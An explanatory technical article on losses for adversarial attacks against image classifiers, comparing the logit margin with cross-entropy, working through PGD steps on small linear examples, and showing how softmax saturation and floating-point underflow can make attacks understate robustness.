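# The logit margin as an attack loss: how pre-softmax scores are used to find adversarial examples

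## What does an attack on a classifier try to optimise?

An adversarial attack on a classifier is a search for a small change to an input, such as a photograph, that makes the classifier give it a wrong label. Researchers run these attacks chiefly to measure how robust a model is. Most strong attacks use numerical optimisation. The attacker chooses a loss, which is a number that depends on the input, and adjusts the input in small steps to raise or lower that number. A popular loss is the logit margin, the gap between the classifier's raw score for the correct label and its highest raw score for any other label. The main alternative is cross-entropy, which developers usually minimise when they train the classifier. An attack with an unsuitable loss can miss small changes that would cause a wrong label, making the model look more robust than it is.

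### From input to label

An image classifier takes in a list of pixel values, x. In CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values apiece, so x holds 3,072 numbers. The layers of the network turn x into one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, z_1 to z_K for K classes, and they can take any value, positive or negative. A last function, the softmax, converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

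p_i = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

The label is the class with the highest probability. The exponential function preserves order, so this is also the class with the largest logit, and anyone who needs only the label can skip the softmax.

Suppose a classifier with three classes, cat, dog and fox, gives a picture of a cat the logits 4, 2 and 1. The softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, so the classifier labels the picture "cat". Cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct label y, here −log 0.844, or about 0.17. Written in logits, it is −z_y + log[exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]. It is near zero when the probability of the correct label is near 1, and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Training lowers the cross-entropy by changing the network's weights, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed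 and raises it by changing the picture.

A decision boundary consists of the inputs at which two classes tie for the largest logit. For example, it may separate inputs labelled "cat" from inputs labelled "dog". The input space has one dimension for each number in the input, and the boundaries in it are flat for a linear classifier and curved for a deep network. An attack succeeds when it moves the input across a boundary.

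### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input x′ that lies close to a natural input x but that the classifier gets wrong. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first noticed such examples in image classification, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) recount in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the paper that made the logit margin a common attack loss. A precise definition must specify what the attacker wants, what they may change and what they know. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call these assumptions the threat model in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, and argue that nobody can properly falsify a claim of robustness without one.

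An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong label t. Carlini and Wagner regard an untargeted attack as a version of running a targeted attack on every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original input, one that takes less computation but is often less accurate. The difficulty of a targeted attack depends heavily on t, so they report results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest.

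Two measures of how "close" a changed image is to the original are standard. The l2 norm of a change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The perturbation budget, ε, is the maximum allowed value of whichever norm the evaluator has chosen. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, set ε at 8/255 for l∞ and 0.5 for l2 on CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

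The two budgets allow different changes. Under the l∞ budget, an attacker can shift all 3,072 values by about 0.031 each, for a total l2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 budget. An attacker with the l2 budget can instead change a single colour value by half its range, which far exceeds the l∞ limit. A robustness figure is therefore hard to interpret without its norm and ε.

The budget also has to be small enough that the true label cannot change. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point to earlier work that claimed 70% accuracy at an l∞ budget of 0.7. An attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey rectangle, so no classifier could have reached that accuracy. Carlini and colleagues concede that even sensible budgets model real attackers poorly, but argue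 that a model that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too.

The attacker is usually assumed to have white-box access, meaning access to the complete model, including all its parameters. This assumption follows Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography that a system's security must not depend on keeping its design secret. White-box access also permits the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measurement of robustness, which is why it is widely used, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025). In practice, it lets the attacker compute gradients. Developers use backpropagation to calculate how each weight affects the loss, and attackers can use it to calculate how each pixel does.

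### Why the attacker needs a substitute for the label

An attacker wants to change the classifier's label. A step function that equals 0 while the label is right and 1 once it is wrong measures this directly, but its gradient is zero everywhere except on the decision boundary, where it is undefined. Suppose that a slight change to one pixel lowers the probability of "cat", the correct label, from 0.844 to 0.843. The step function stays at 0 because the label is still "cat", but cross-entropy rises from 0.170 to 0.171, so the attacker can see that the change is worth making.

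Trial and error is a poor substitute for that kind of guidance. Carlini and colleagues calculate, for random testing in general, that a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion trials.

Attackers optimise a smoother function of the network's output instead of the label itself. Carlini and Wagner describe the condition that the label equals t as "highly non-linear", so they use a function f that is zero or negative exactly when the classifier outputs t. The logit margin, with the appropriate sign, meets that requirement.

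Cross-entropy is a less exact guide to whether the predicted label is correct. The classifier always predicts the correct class if that class has a probability above one half, and never does if the probability is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes, a cross-entropy below 0.69 therefore means the label is correct, one above 2.30 means it is wrong, and one in between is compatible with either. Suppose there are three classes and the first is correct. Probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 give a cross-entropy of 0.92 and the correct label, while 0.45, 0.55 and 0 give a cross-entropy of only 0.80 and the wrong label. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy would prefer the first outcome, even though the attack fails there. This cannot happen with two classes, because the label changes exactly when the probability of the correct class drops below one half.

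*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) gives a worked example of this mismatch. An input sits at the point (0, −1) in a plane, and the attacker may move it a distance of 0.8. The move that maximises cross-entropy goes straight up to (0, −0.2), where the label is still correct. A diagonal move of the same length, about 0.57 in each direction, changes the label, and a search on the margin finds it. This constructed example proves that even a perfect maximiser of cross-entropy can miss an adversarial example, but it does not show that this happens often in trained networks.

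### Two ways to pose the search

With a substitute loss in hand, the attacker can ask for the smallest change that succeeds:

minimise the distance between x and x′, subject to the label of x′ being t

Carlini and Wagner start from this form but fold the awkward condition on the label into the quantity to minimise, which becomes the distance plus c times f(x′). The constant c sets how much changing the label matters relative to keeping the perturbation small, and they use binary search to find a suitable value.

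The other way is to fix the budget and ask for the highest loss within it:

maximise L(x′, y), subject to the distance between x and x′ being at most ε

Mądry and colleagues made this form central, partly because it also gives a method for training, which is to repeatedly find the worst change within the budget and train the network on the result. They illustrate it in two dimensions with points that a straight line can separate. Around each point they draw a square, which is the shape of an l∞ budget in the plane. Some squares cross the line, and the parts on the far side contain the adversarial examples. A boundary that keeps each square entirely on the correct side has to be much more complicated.

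The smallest-change form yields more information, because the exact distance from each test input to its nearest adversarial example would determine the robust accuracy at every ε. It can also require far more computation. When Carlini and Wagner compared loss functions, they ran 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 gradient steps in each, or 200,000 steps per attack. The hardest attack that Mądry and colleagues ran directly on their CIFAR-10 network took 20 steps.

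### One step of projected gradient descent

Those 20 steps are steps of projected gradient descent, or PGD, the standard method for the fixed-budget form. (The attacker in fact climbs, since the loss is to go up; the name comes from descent on the negative of the loss.) For an l∞ budget one step is

x_new = Π[ x_old + α · sign(∇L) ]

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values at x_old, α is the step size, and Π stands for projection, the return to the nearest point within the budget.

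With ε = 8 and α = 2, the values that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, a pixel that starts at 100 on the scale from 0 to 255 moves in steps of 2 and can end up at most 8 from where it started. The attacker first computes the gradient of the loss. If the gradient's entry for this pixel is positive, brightening the pixel raises the loss, so the value goes to 102; if the entry is negative, it goes to 98. Every other pixel also moves by 2, in the direction given by its own entry. The attacker then computes a new gradient at the new image and steps again. After four upward steps, the pixel is at 108, the limit set by ε. A fifth would take it to 110, so the projection sets it back to 108. Values must also stay between 0 and 255 so that the result is still an image.

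The attack uses the sign of the gradient because the l∞ budget limits each pixel separately. For a small step, the loss changes by roughly the sum, over all pixels, of each gradient entry times the change to that pixel. If no pixel may change by more than α, this sum is largest when every pixel changes by the full α in the direction of its gradient entry's sign. An entry of 0.000001 therefore moves its pixel as far as an entry of 10, while an entry of exactly zero leaves its pixel unchanged. Under an l2 budget, the attack instead follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length.

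The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and faster attack, takes a single step of size ε from the original image. PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget, and a careful attacker restarts it several times.

### Robust accuracy as an upper bound

Evaluators summarise the results of such attacks as robust accuracy, which strictly means the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every change within the budget. Computing it requires determining, for each input, whether any adversarial example exists within that budget. Croce and colleagues note that this problem is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general) even for single-layer networks. Papers instead report the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly after a particular attack. A successful attack proves that an input is not robust, but an attack can also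 miss an adversarial example that exists. The reported figure is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and a weaker attack produces a higher figure.

Mądry and colleagues supply a clean illustration, since the network and the budget stay the same throughout and only the attack changes:

| Attack on the CIFAR-10 network (l∞, ε = 8 of 255) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM, one step | 56.1% |
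| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

An evaluator who had stopped at FGSM would have overestimated this network's robust accuracy by ten points. Accuracy can fall further than the last row shows. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran a combination of four attacks on 49 published models. The robust accuracy of one, a CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues, fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, a modest correction that left it a serious defence. Others lost much more. One model fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%, and in all but one of the 49 cases the new figure was lower than the published one.

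In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the difference between the model's true adversarial risk and the risk that the attack measures. A defence can improve its score by removing adversarial examples or by making them harder to find, and the score alone does not show which it did. One defence for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, had 75% accuracy under the attack in its original evaluation and 0% under theirs.

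Mathematical certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving that certain inputs have no adversarial example within the budget. This bound is often far below the true value, but occasionally it nearly meets the upper bound found by attacks. For one network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Croce and Hein cite a proven lower bound of 93.32%, and their own attacks reduced accuracy to 93.96%, so the true value lies between the two. Most models have no useful certificate, so attacks are the only evidence of how robust they are.

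For language models, *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) also treats the result of a white-box attack as an upper bound on worst-case robustness. It adds that the result should be a conservative estimate of robustness against attackers who know less, since they should do no better. This second claim holds only if the white-box attack is strong. On one CIFAR-10 defence in Croce and Hein's evaluation, a gradient-free attack reduced accuracy to 20.44%, while the best of the three gradient-based attacks reduced it only to 32.34%.

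More steps and restarts do not always close such gaps. Croce and Hein attribute the failures of standard PGD to its fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss.

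## What does the logit margin measure, and how does an attack use it?

The logit margin is the lead that the correct class y holds over its strongest competitor:

m(x) = z_y − max z_i, over all classes i other than y

It is positive while the label is correct and negative once another class has overtaken y. An attacker who will accept any wrong label reverses the sign and tries to push the result above zero:

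L(x) = max z_i − z_y

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, call the largest of the differences z_j − z_y, one for each wrong class j, the margin loss. Croce and Hein call it the CW loss, after Carlini and Wagner. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* uses "negative margin" for the whole list of differences.

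The margin is the natural logarithm of p_y / p_r, where r is the strongest competitor to class y. Dividing one softmax probability by the other cancels the sum they share, which leaves p_y / p_r = exp(z_y − z_r). The picture of a cat with logits 4, 2 and 1 has a margin of 2, so its probabilities of 0.844 for "cat" and 0.114 for "dog" differ by a factor of e², about 7.4. Adding the same number to every logit changes neither the margin nor the probabilities. Multiplying every logit by ten makes the margin ten times as large without changing any input's label, so the size of a margin alone does not show how far an input is from the decision boundary.

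### A step on a linear classifier

Consider a classifier with two input values, x_1 and x_2, and three classes, whose logits are

z_A = 2x_1, z_B = 2x_2, z_C = −x_2

The weights are (2, 0) for class A, (0, 2) for B and (0, −1) for C. The input x = (1, 0.5) belongs to class A and has logits 2, 1 and −0.5, so the classifier labels it correctly with a margin of 1 and a margin loss of −1.

Only two logits enter the margin loss at any one point, so its gradient is a difference of two gradients:

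∇L = ∇z_r − ∇z_y

A small step along this gradient raises the rival's logit relative to the correct one. In a linear classifier, the gradient of a logit is its list of weights, so here ∇L = (0, 2) − (2, 0) = (−2, 2). The attacker therefore lowers x_1 and raises x_2.

A sign step of 0.3, as in PGD under an l∞ budget, moves the input to (0.7, 0.8). The logits become 1.4, 1.6 and −0.8, and the label changes to B. The margin loss rises from −1 to 0.2.

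A smaller step would have been enough. Moving both values by a distance s in the right directions raises the loss by 4s, so the loss reaches zero at s = 0.25. This is the l∞ distance from x to the boundary between A and B. Under the l2 norm, the best direction is that of the gradient itself, whose length is √8, or about 2.83. The distance is then 1/2.83, or about 0.354. For any pair of classes in a linear classifier,

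distance to their boundary = difference of their logits / size of its gradient

where "size" means the sum of the absolute entries for an l∞ distance and the Euclidean length for an l2 distance. Multiplying all the weights by ten would give a margin of 10 and a gradient size of 40, and the l∞ distance would still be 0.25.

In a deep network the gradient changes from point to point, so the formula gives only an estimate, which is poor when the boundary is far away or the network curves sharply. PGD therefore takes many short steps.

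### The rival can change

The wrong class with the largest logit does not always have the nearest boundary. For example, a fourth class, D, with weights (−2, 5) has a logit of only 0.5 at x = (1, 0.5), which is lower than B's. But the gradient of z_D − z_A is (−4, 5), with absolute entries that sum to 9, so the l∞ distance to the boundary with D is 1.5/9, or about 0.167. The boundary with B is 50% farther away.

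An attacker who takes sign steps of 0.15 first moves towards B, which has the largest wrong logit. This step leads to (0.85, 0.65), where the logits of A, B and D are 1.7, 1.3 and 1.55. D now has the largest wrong logit, so the maximum in the margin loss selects D without the attacker having to choose it, and the gradient changes from (−2, 2) to (−4, 5). The second step leads to (0.7, 0.8), where D has the largest logit, 2.6, and the model predicts D.

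The same mechanism can also lead the attack away from an adversarial example. In the original three-class example, suppose the l∞ budget is 0.6 and the attack starts at a random point within it. Wherever x_2 is below zero, C has a larger logit than B and is therefore the rival. The gradient there is (−2, −1), so the steps lead down and to the left until they reach the corner (0.4, −0.1), where A's logit is 0.8 and C's is only 0.1. From a start with x_2 above zero, the steps lead to (0.4, 1.1), where B's logit is 2.2 and A's is 0.8. Since x_2 can start anywhere between −0.1 and 1.1, one random start in twelve fails, although an adversarial example exists and every gradient along the way is correct.

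Gowal and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which half of all starting points lead to the wrong end of the allowed interval, so two random starts find the adversarial example 75% of the time. In a more extreme version, two starts succeed only 25% of the time.

### Aiming at a chosen class

A targeted attacker needs class t to beat every other class, including the correct one. The matching loss compares z_t with the largest of the other logits. Carlini and Wagner write it as a quantity to minimise:

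f(x′) = max(largest other logit − z_t, 0)

The outer maximum keeps f at zero once t has the highest logit, so from then on their search only shrinks the perturbation. They later replace the zero with −κ, where κ is the lead the attacker wants t to have over every other class. Attackers who work within a fixed perturbation budget can leave out this floor, since they aren't also minimizing the perturbation's size.

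A simpler loss, z_t − z_y, compares only the logits of the target and the correct class. Gowal and colleagues call it the logit difference, while *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) uses the name "targeted margin loss". The second name is slightly misleading because the loss can be positive when the model predicts neither class, as happens if the correct class has a logit of 1, the target 2 and some third class 3. That outcome is a success only for an untargeted attack.

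The simplest form raises z_t without using any other logit. Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, call this form the "logit loss" and Carlini and Wagner's the "multi-target logit loss", because people had used "logit loss" for both. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) calls the single-logit form the "simple logit loss".

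The table gives all four forms as quantities that the attack tries to increase. In the table, r is the wrong class with the largest logit, and s is the class other than t with the largest logit.

| Form | Quantity to raise | Gradient | What a positive value proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted margin loss | z_r − z_y | ∇z_r − ∇z_y | The label is wrong |
| Targeted margin loss | z_t − z_s | ∇z_t − ∇z_s | The label is t |
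| Two-label form | z_t − z_y | ∇z_t − ∇z_y | The label is wrong, but it may not be t |
| Single-logit form | z_t | ∇z_t | Nothing about the label |

In the linear classifier, the single-logit form needs a larger step than the margin loss to reach the boundary. Suppose the attacker wants B and raises z_B alone. The gradient of z_B is (0, 2), so a sign step changes only x_2. A step of 0.3 gives (1, 0.8), with logits of 2 for A and 1.6 for B, and the label does not change. The attacker needs a step of 0.5 to reach the boundary, and lowering z_A alone also takes 0.5. The margin loss needs only 0.25 because it changes both inputs at once.

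In a deep network, the other logits may rise along with z_t. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) averaged the logits of 50 adversarial images made on a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. As the attack ran under the single-logit loss, the target's logit and its lead over the other classes kept growing, but the logits of other wrong classes also rose considerably. Still, the loss has the advantage that its derivative with respect to z_t never shrinks. *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024) writes the loss as −z_t and notes that this derivative is always −1. The single-logit loss is mainly used in transfer attacks, which build an adversarial example on one model and try it on another.

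The two-label form gives the untargeted attacker a way round the problem of bad starting points, which is to run a separate search for each wrong class. In the three-class example, the gradient of z_B − z_A is (−2, 2) everywhere, so a search for B reaches (0.4, 1.1) from any start. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* proves a more general statement. Take the largest value that z_j − z_y can reach over all wrong classes j and all perturbations within the budget. If it is positive, the perturbation that attains it produces an adversarial example, and if it is zero or negative, no adversarial example exists. (The proof ignores exact ties.)

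The argument applies to any network. An input is mislabelled when some wrong class has a larger logit than y, and if no perturbation within the budget causes this, y keeps the largest logit for all of them. Maximising the margin loss therefore finds an adversarial example whenever one exists, just as maximising the step function that records whether the label is wrong would. This is guaranteed only at the true maximum, and gradient steps on a deep network can stop well short of it.

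All of these losses also apply to any other system that outputs the option with the highest score, such as a language model that always picks its highest-scoring next token.

### Where cross-entropy and the label disagree

Cross-entropy depends on all the logits at once. Rearranging the gradient that Croce and Hein give for it yields

∇CE = sum of p_i (∇z_i − ∇z_y), over all classes i other than y

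Each bracket is the gradient of a two-label loss, so cross-entropy's gradient is a sum of the directions towards all the wrong classes, weighted by their current probabilities. At x = (1, 0.5), the three-class example has probabilities of 0.690, 0.254 and 0.057 for A, B and C. The weighted sum is 0.254 × (−2, 2) + 0.057 × (−2, −1), or about (−0.62, 0.45). Its signs match those of the margin's gradient, so both losses give the same step under an l∞ budget. Under an l2 budget, the cross-entropy step points further left than the margin step because it includes the small term for C.

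The blend does more harm when the wrong classes lie in opposite directions. This explains the earlier example from *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, where the attacker starts at (0, −1) and cross-entropy leads straight up to a point with the correct label. At the start, the two wrong classes tie, and the directions towards them are (−1, 1) and (1, 1). Their horizontal parts cancel in the blend, leaving only the upward part. An attacker who uses the margin must choose one of the two classes, and the diagonal path towards either one crosses a boundary after a distance of about 0.71, within the allowed 0.8.

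Even where the direction is sound, a cross-entropy value between log 2 and log K does not show whether the attack has succeeded, because the predicted label may be correct or wrong. Le, Dao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* that the loss can come arbitrarily close to log K when the label is correct and to log 2 when it is wrong. The margin loss takes separate ranges of values for correct and wrong labels, if a tie counts as an error.

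Two sets of ten logits come close to these extremes:

- The correct class has a logit of 0.01 and the other nine have 0. The label is correct, the cross-entropy is 2.29 and the margin loss is −0.01.
- The correct class has a logit of 0, one rival has 0.01 and the other eight have −10. The label is wrong, the cross-entropy is 0.70 and the margin loss is 0.01.

The failed attack has a cross-entropy more than three times as high as the successful one. Cross-entropies between log 2 and log K can occur whether an attack succeeds or fails, so this range widens as the number of classes, K, grows. For the 1,000 classes of the usual ImageNet task, it runs from 0.69 to 6.91.

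Attacks on trained networks produce such pairs too. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Difference Maximization*, report two perturbed versions of the same CIFAR-10 image, both made with an l∞ budget of 8/255:

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct label | 30.25% | 34.74% |
| Cross-entropy | 1.196 | 1.057 |
| Logit of the correct label | 1.438 | 2.864 |
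| Largest wrong logit | 1.036 | 3.367 |
| Margin loss | −0.402 | 0.503 |
| Label | Correct | Wrong |

The first version has the higher cross-entropy, but the model still labels it correctly. The probability taken from the correct label is spread over many classes. The most probable wrong class has 20.24%, and the other eight share about half of the total. In the second version, one wrong class has 57.45% and the other eight share less than 8%. An attacker who kept the version with the higher cross-entropy would have discarded the adversarial example. How often this happens cannot be judged from one pair. An attacker can avoid this particular mistake by checking the label after every step, but checking does not help if following cross-entropy has led the whole search away from the inputs that would have changed the label.

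Liu and colleagues conclude that the attacker should maximise the largest probability of any wrong label minus the probability of the correct label. This gap has the same sign as the margin loss, since the softmax preserves the order of the logits. They expect an attacker who maximises the gap directly to get stuck in local optima, so their attack first lowers the probability of the correct label and then increases the gap.

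The sign of the margin loss shows whether a single input is classified correctly, but the average loss over a dataset doesn't show how many inputs are. Suppose one classifier gets 99 of 100 images wrong, each with a margin loss of 0.01, and gets the last one right with a margin loss of −1,000. Its average loss is about −10. A second classifier gets all 100 right with a margin loss of −1 each, so its average is −1. Lower is better for a classifier, so the first one has the better average despite its 99 errors.

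Le and colleagues prove that no smooth loss fixes this. Their results cover the usual limit on how much an attacker can change each image, as well as a limit on the average change over a dataset, which lets the attacker change some images more than others. A loss is certain to rank classifiers in the same order as their robust accuracy only if it is a step function. For each label, it must take one value on all correct outputs and a higher value on all wrong ones, with the same gap for every label. Such a loss is flat wherever the label is correct, so it gives an attacker no gradient to follow. Any loss that does provide one, including cross-entropy, the margin loss and the DLR loss (a rescaled version of the margin), must fail to rank some pair of classifiers correctly. Under each of these three losses, a classifier with almost no robust accuracy can have a lower worst-case loss than one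 with perfect robust accuracy.

The classifiers in the proof are artificial, but Le and colleagues also found a milder case among trained ones. They compared a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 with eight other models, and one of the eight had both higher accuracy under attack and higher cross-entropy than the ResNet-18 for all three kinds of budget they used. An evaluator can therefore use the margin loss to search for each image's adversarial example, but should compare models by counting the labels that change.

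## Why does the softmax hide the gradient an attack needs?

When a classifier is very confident in the correct label, cross-entropy gives an attacker almost no gradient to follow. The cause is the softmax, whose probabilities are the weights in the gradient given in the previous section:

∇CE = sum of p_i (∇z_i − ∇z_y), over all classes i other than y

The weights in this sum add up to 1 − p_y, so they all approach zero as p_y approaches 1. The gradient then shrinks too, however large the differences in brackets are.

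For the picture of a cat with logits 4, 2 and 1, the weights add up to 1 − p_y = 0.156. If every logit were ten times as large, the decision boundaries would stay where they are, but the weights would add up to only 0.000000002. The gradients of the logits would be ten times as large, but the weights would be about 75 million times smaller. With a large margin m and one rival well ahead of the others, 1 − p_y is close to exp(−m), so each extra unit of margin shrinks it by a factor of about 2.7. This is called saturation. The margin loss avoids it because its gradient, ∇z_r − ∇z_y, is not weighted by a probability.

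### Targeted attacks saturate later

A targeted attacker usually lowers the cross-entropy of the target class t, which means raising log p_t. Putting t in place of y and reversing the sign gives the gradient

∇ log p_t = sum of p_i (∇z_t − ∇z_i), over all classes i other than t

Here the weights add up to 1 − p_t. At the start of an attack on a confident model, the correct class has nearly all the probability, so the gradient is almost exactly ∇z_t − ∇z_y. It shrinks toward zero only as p_t nears 1, after the attack has succeeded. This doesn't affect an attacker who needs only the label, although it matters to one who wants the example to fool other models too.

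The gradient of untargeted cross-entropy is weakest at the start, when the model is confident and correct, and strongest after the attack succeeds, when the true class's probability p_y is small. An untargeted attacker could avoid this by running a targeted search for each wrong class, but with K classes that would take K − 1 searches instead of one.

Some attackers raise the probability p_t instead of its logarithm. This multiplies the gradient by p_t, so the weights add up to p_t(1 − p_t), which is close to zero when p_t is near 0 or 1.

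| Quantity to raise | Sum of the weights | Confident in the correct label | Confident in the wrong label or target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted cross-entropy, −log p_y | 1 − p_y | Near 0 | Near 1 |
| Targeted cross-entropy, log p_t | 1 − p_t | Near 1 | Near 0 |
| Target probability, p_t | p_t(1 − p_t) | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Margin loss, either kind | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analyses numerical errors separately for untargeted and targeted cross-entropy, before and after the attack succeeds. Its experiments cover only untargeted attacks, so they don't test the analysis of targeted ones.

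### Why a tiny gradient need not stop the attack

The size of the gradient does not affect a PGD step, which uses only the signs of the gradient's entries under an l∞ budget and a rescaled gradient under an l2 budget. Saturation would therefore not weaken these attacks if computers used exact arithmetic.

Computers usually run neural networks in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps 24 significant binary digits of each number. The next number it can represent above 1 is 1 + 2^−23, or about 1.00000012. Near zero the representable numbers are much closer together, and the smallest positive one is 2^−149, about 1.4 × 10^−45. The computer can therefore store a tiny number on its own, but adding that number to 1 gives exactly 1.

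To compute the softmax, software first subtracts the largest logit from every logit, because the exponential of 89 exceeds the largest 32-bit floating-point number. If the model classifies the input correctly, the shifted logit of the correct class is 0 and its exponential is 1. The exponentials of the other classes add up to a small number s, so p_y = 1/(1 + s). Once s is no larger than 2^−24, half the gap between 1 and the next 32-bit floating-point number, 1 + s rounds to 1 and p_y is exactly 1. The coefficient of ∇z_y in the gradient is p_y − 1, which is then exactly 0.

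Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, put this threshold at a margin of about 16.6, since exp(−m) equals 2^−24 when m is 24 ln 2, or 16.64. Their margin is −log s, which is measured against the combined exponentials of all the wrong classes rather than the largest wrong logit alone. The two measures agree when one wrong class dominates, but with nine equal wrong logits, their margin is lower by log 9, about 2.2.

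The rivals' terms survive because the software computes each p_i separately, without adding it to 1. The gradient it returns is then

sum of p_i ∇z_i, over all classes i other than y

The attacker wants to raise the rivals' logits relative to the correct one, but this gradient only raises the rivals' logits and ignores the correct one. Both its size and its direction are therefore wrong, and taking the sign does not fix the direction.

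Barron and colleagues give the example of logits 9, −9 and −9, with the first class correct. The exact derivatives of cross-entropy with respect to the three logits are about −3.0 × 10^−8, 1.5 × 10^−8 and 1.5 × 10^−8, which add up to zero. Standard software returns 0 for the first and the right values for the other two. The error begins slightly before the threshold, because 1 + s can take only a few values there. The term for the correct label is about twice its true size just below a margin of 16.6, and 0 just above it.

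The rivals' terms also vanish at a second threshold, where they become too small for the number format and are replaced with zero, which programmers call underflow. Yu and colleagues place this threshold at a gap of 103.28 for 32-bit arithmetic. That is 149 times the natural logarithm of 2, so it corresponds to the smallest positive number the format can store. Rounding to the nearest number extends the range slightly, to 103.97. Barron and colleagues instead give about 88, which corresponds to 2^−126, the smallest number the format stores with all 24 binary digits, at a gap of 87.3. Smaller numbers lose digits one by one, and some systems replace them with zero at once, so the result at gaps between 87 and 104 depends on the hardware and its settings. Beyond 104 the term is zero on every system, and when every rival is that far behind, the whole gradient is zero and gives the attacker no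 direction.

These thresholds apply only to the softmax. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient from the softmax by further numbers on the way to the pixels, so individual entries of the gradient can underflow earlier.

### The linear example with larger logits

The three-class linear classifier from the previous section shows both failures. Its logits are 2x_1, 2x_2 and −x_2 for classes A, B and C, and the input (1, 0.5) belongs to A. Suppose the l∞ budget is 0.3 and the attacker takes sign steps of 0.3 from the original input. The point (0.7, 0.8) is within the budget and is labeled B. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant does not change any label.

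Multiplying the logits by 50 gives the input logits of 100, 50 and −25. The exact gradient of cross-entropy is very nearly exp(−50) × (−100, 100), so its signs are correct. But in 32-bit arithmetic, the margin of 50 is far above 16.6, so p_A rounds to 1. A's term, the only one that involves x_1, then becomes zero. C is 125 behind A, so its term underflows. Only B's term remains, which is exp(−50) × (0, 100), or about (0, 2 × 10^−20).

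The attacker's first step therefore raises x_2 and leaves x_1 unchanged, reaching (1, 0.8). The logits there are 100, 80 and −40. The margin has fallen to 20, but it is still above 16.6, so the next gradient again points only along x_2. Since x_2 is already at its limit, the projection returns it to 0.8 after every step, and the attack never leaves (1, 0.8), which the model still classifies correctly.

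With the logits multiplied by 110, the margin at the start is 110. B's term now underflows too, so the gradient is exactly (0, 0) and the attacker never leaves (1, 0.5). The margin loss has the gradient (−100, 100) in the first case and (−220, 220) in the second, and one step takes the attacker to (0.7, 0.8) in both.

| Logits multiplied by | Margin at the start | Cross-entropy attack in 32-bit arithmetic | Margin-loss attack |
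|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Succeeds in one step | Succeeds in one step |
| 20 | 20 | Moves x_2 first, then succeeds | Succeeds in one step |
| 50 | 50 | Stays at (1, 0.8) and fails | Succeeds in one step |
| 110 | 110 | Never moves and fails | Succeeds in one step |

The second row shows that an attack can recover after crossing the first threshold. The step to (1, 0.8) leaves a margin of only 8, so A's term returns and the next step lowers x_1.

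Some of the attacks in the third row would succeed from random starting points. If x_1 starts below about 0.966, raising x_2 to 0.8 brings the margin under 16.6, and the attack succeeds. About 44% of random starts within the budget meet this condition. Several restarts would therefore probably find the adversarial example, even though an evaluator who ran the attack once from the original image would report the input as robust.

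Higher precision raises the thresholds but doesn't remove them. In 64-bit arithmetic, the correct label's term disappears at a margin of about 36.7, and the rivals' terms at about 744. The attack on the logits multiplied by 50 now succeeds on its second step, because the margin at (1, 0.8) is 20, which is below 36.7. With the logits multiplied by 110, the margin there is 44, and the attack gets stuck. In bfloat16, a lower-precision 16-bit format common in machine learning, the correct label's term disappears at a margin of about 5.5.

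Barron and colleagues propose computing the correct label's term directly as −s/(1 + s), instead of subtracting 1 from the probability. This keeps the term precise until s underflows. With this change, the attack on the logits multiplied by 50 would succeed in one step. The attack on the logits multiplied by 110 would still fail, because s has underflowed to zero.

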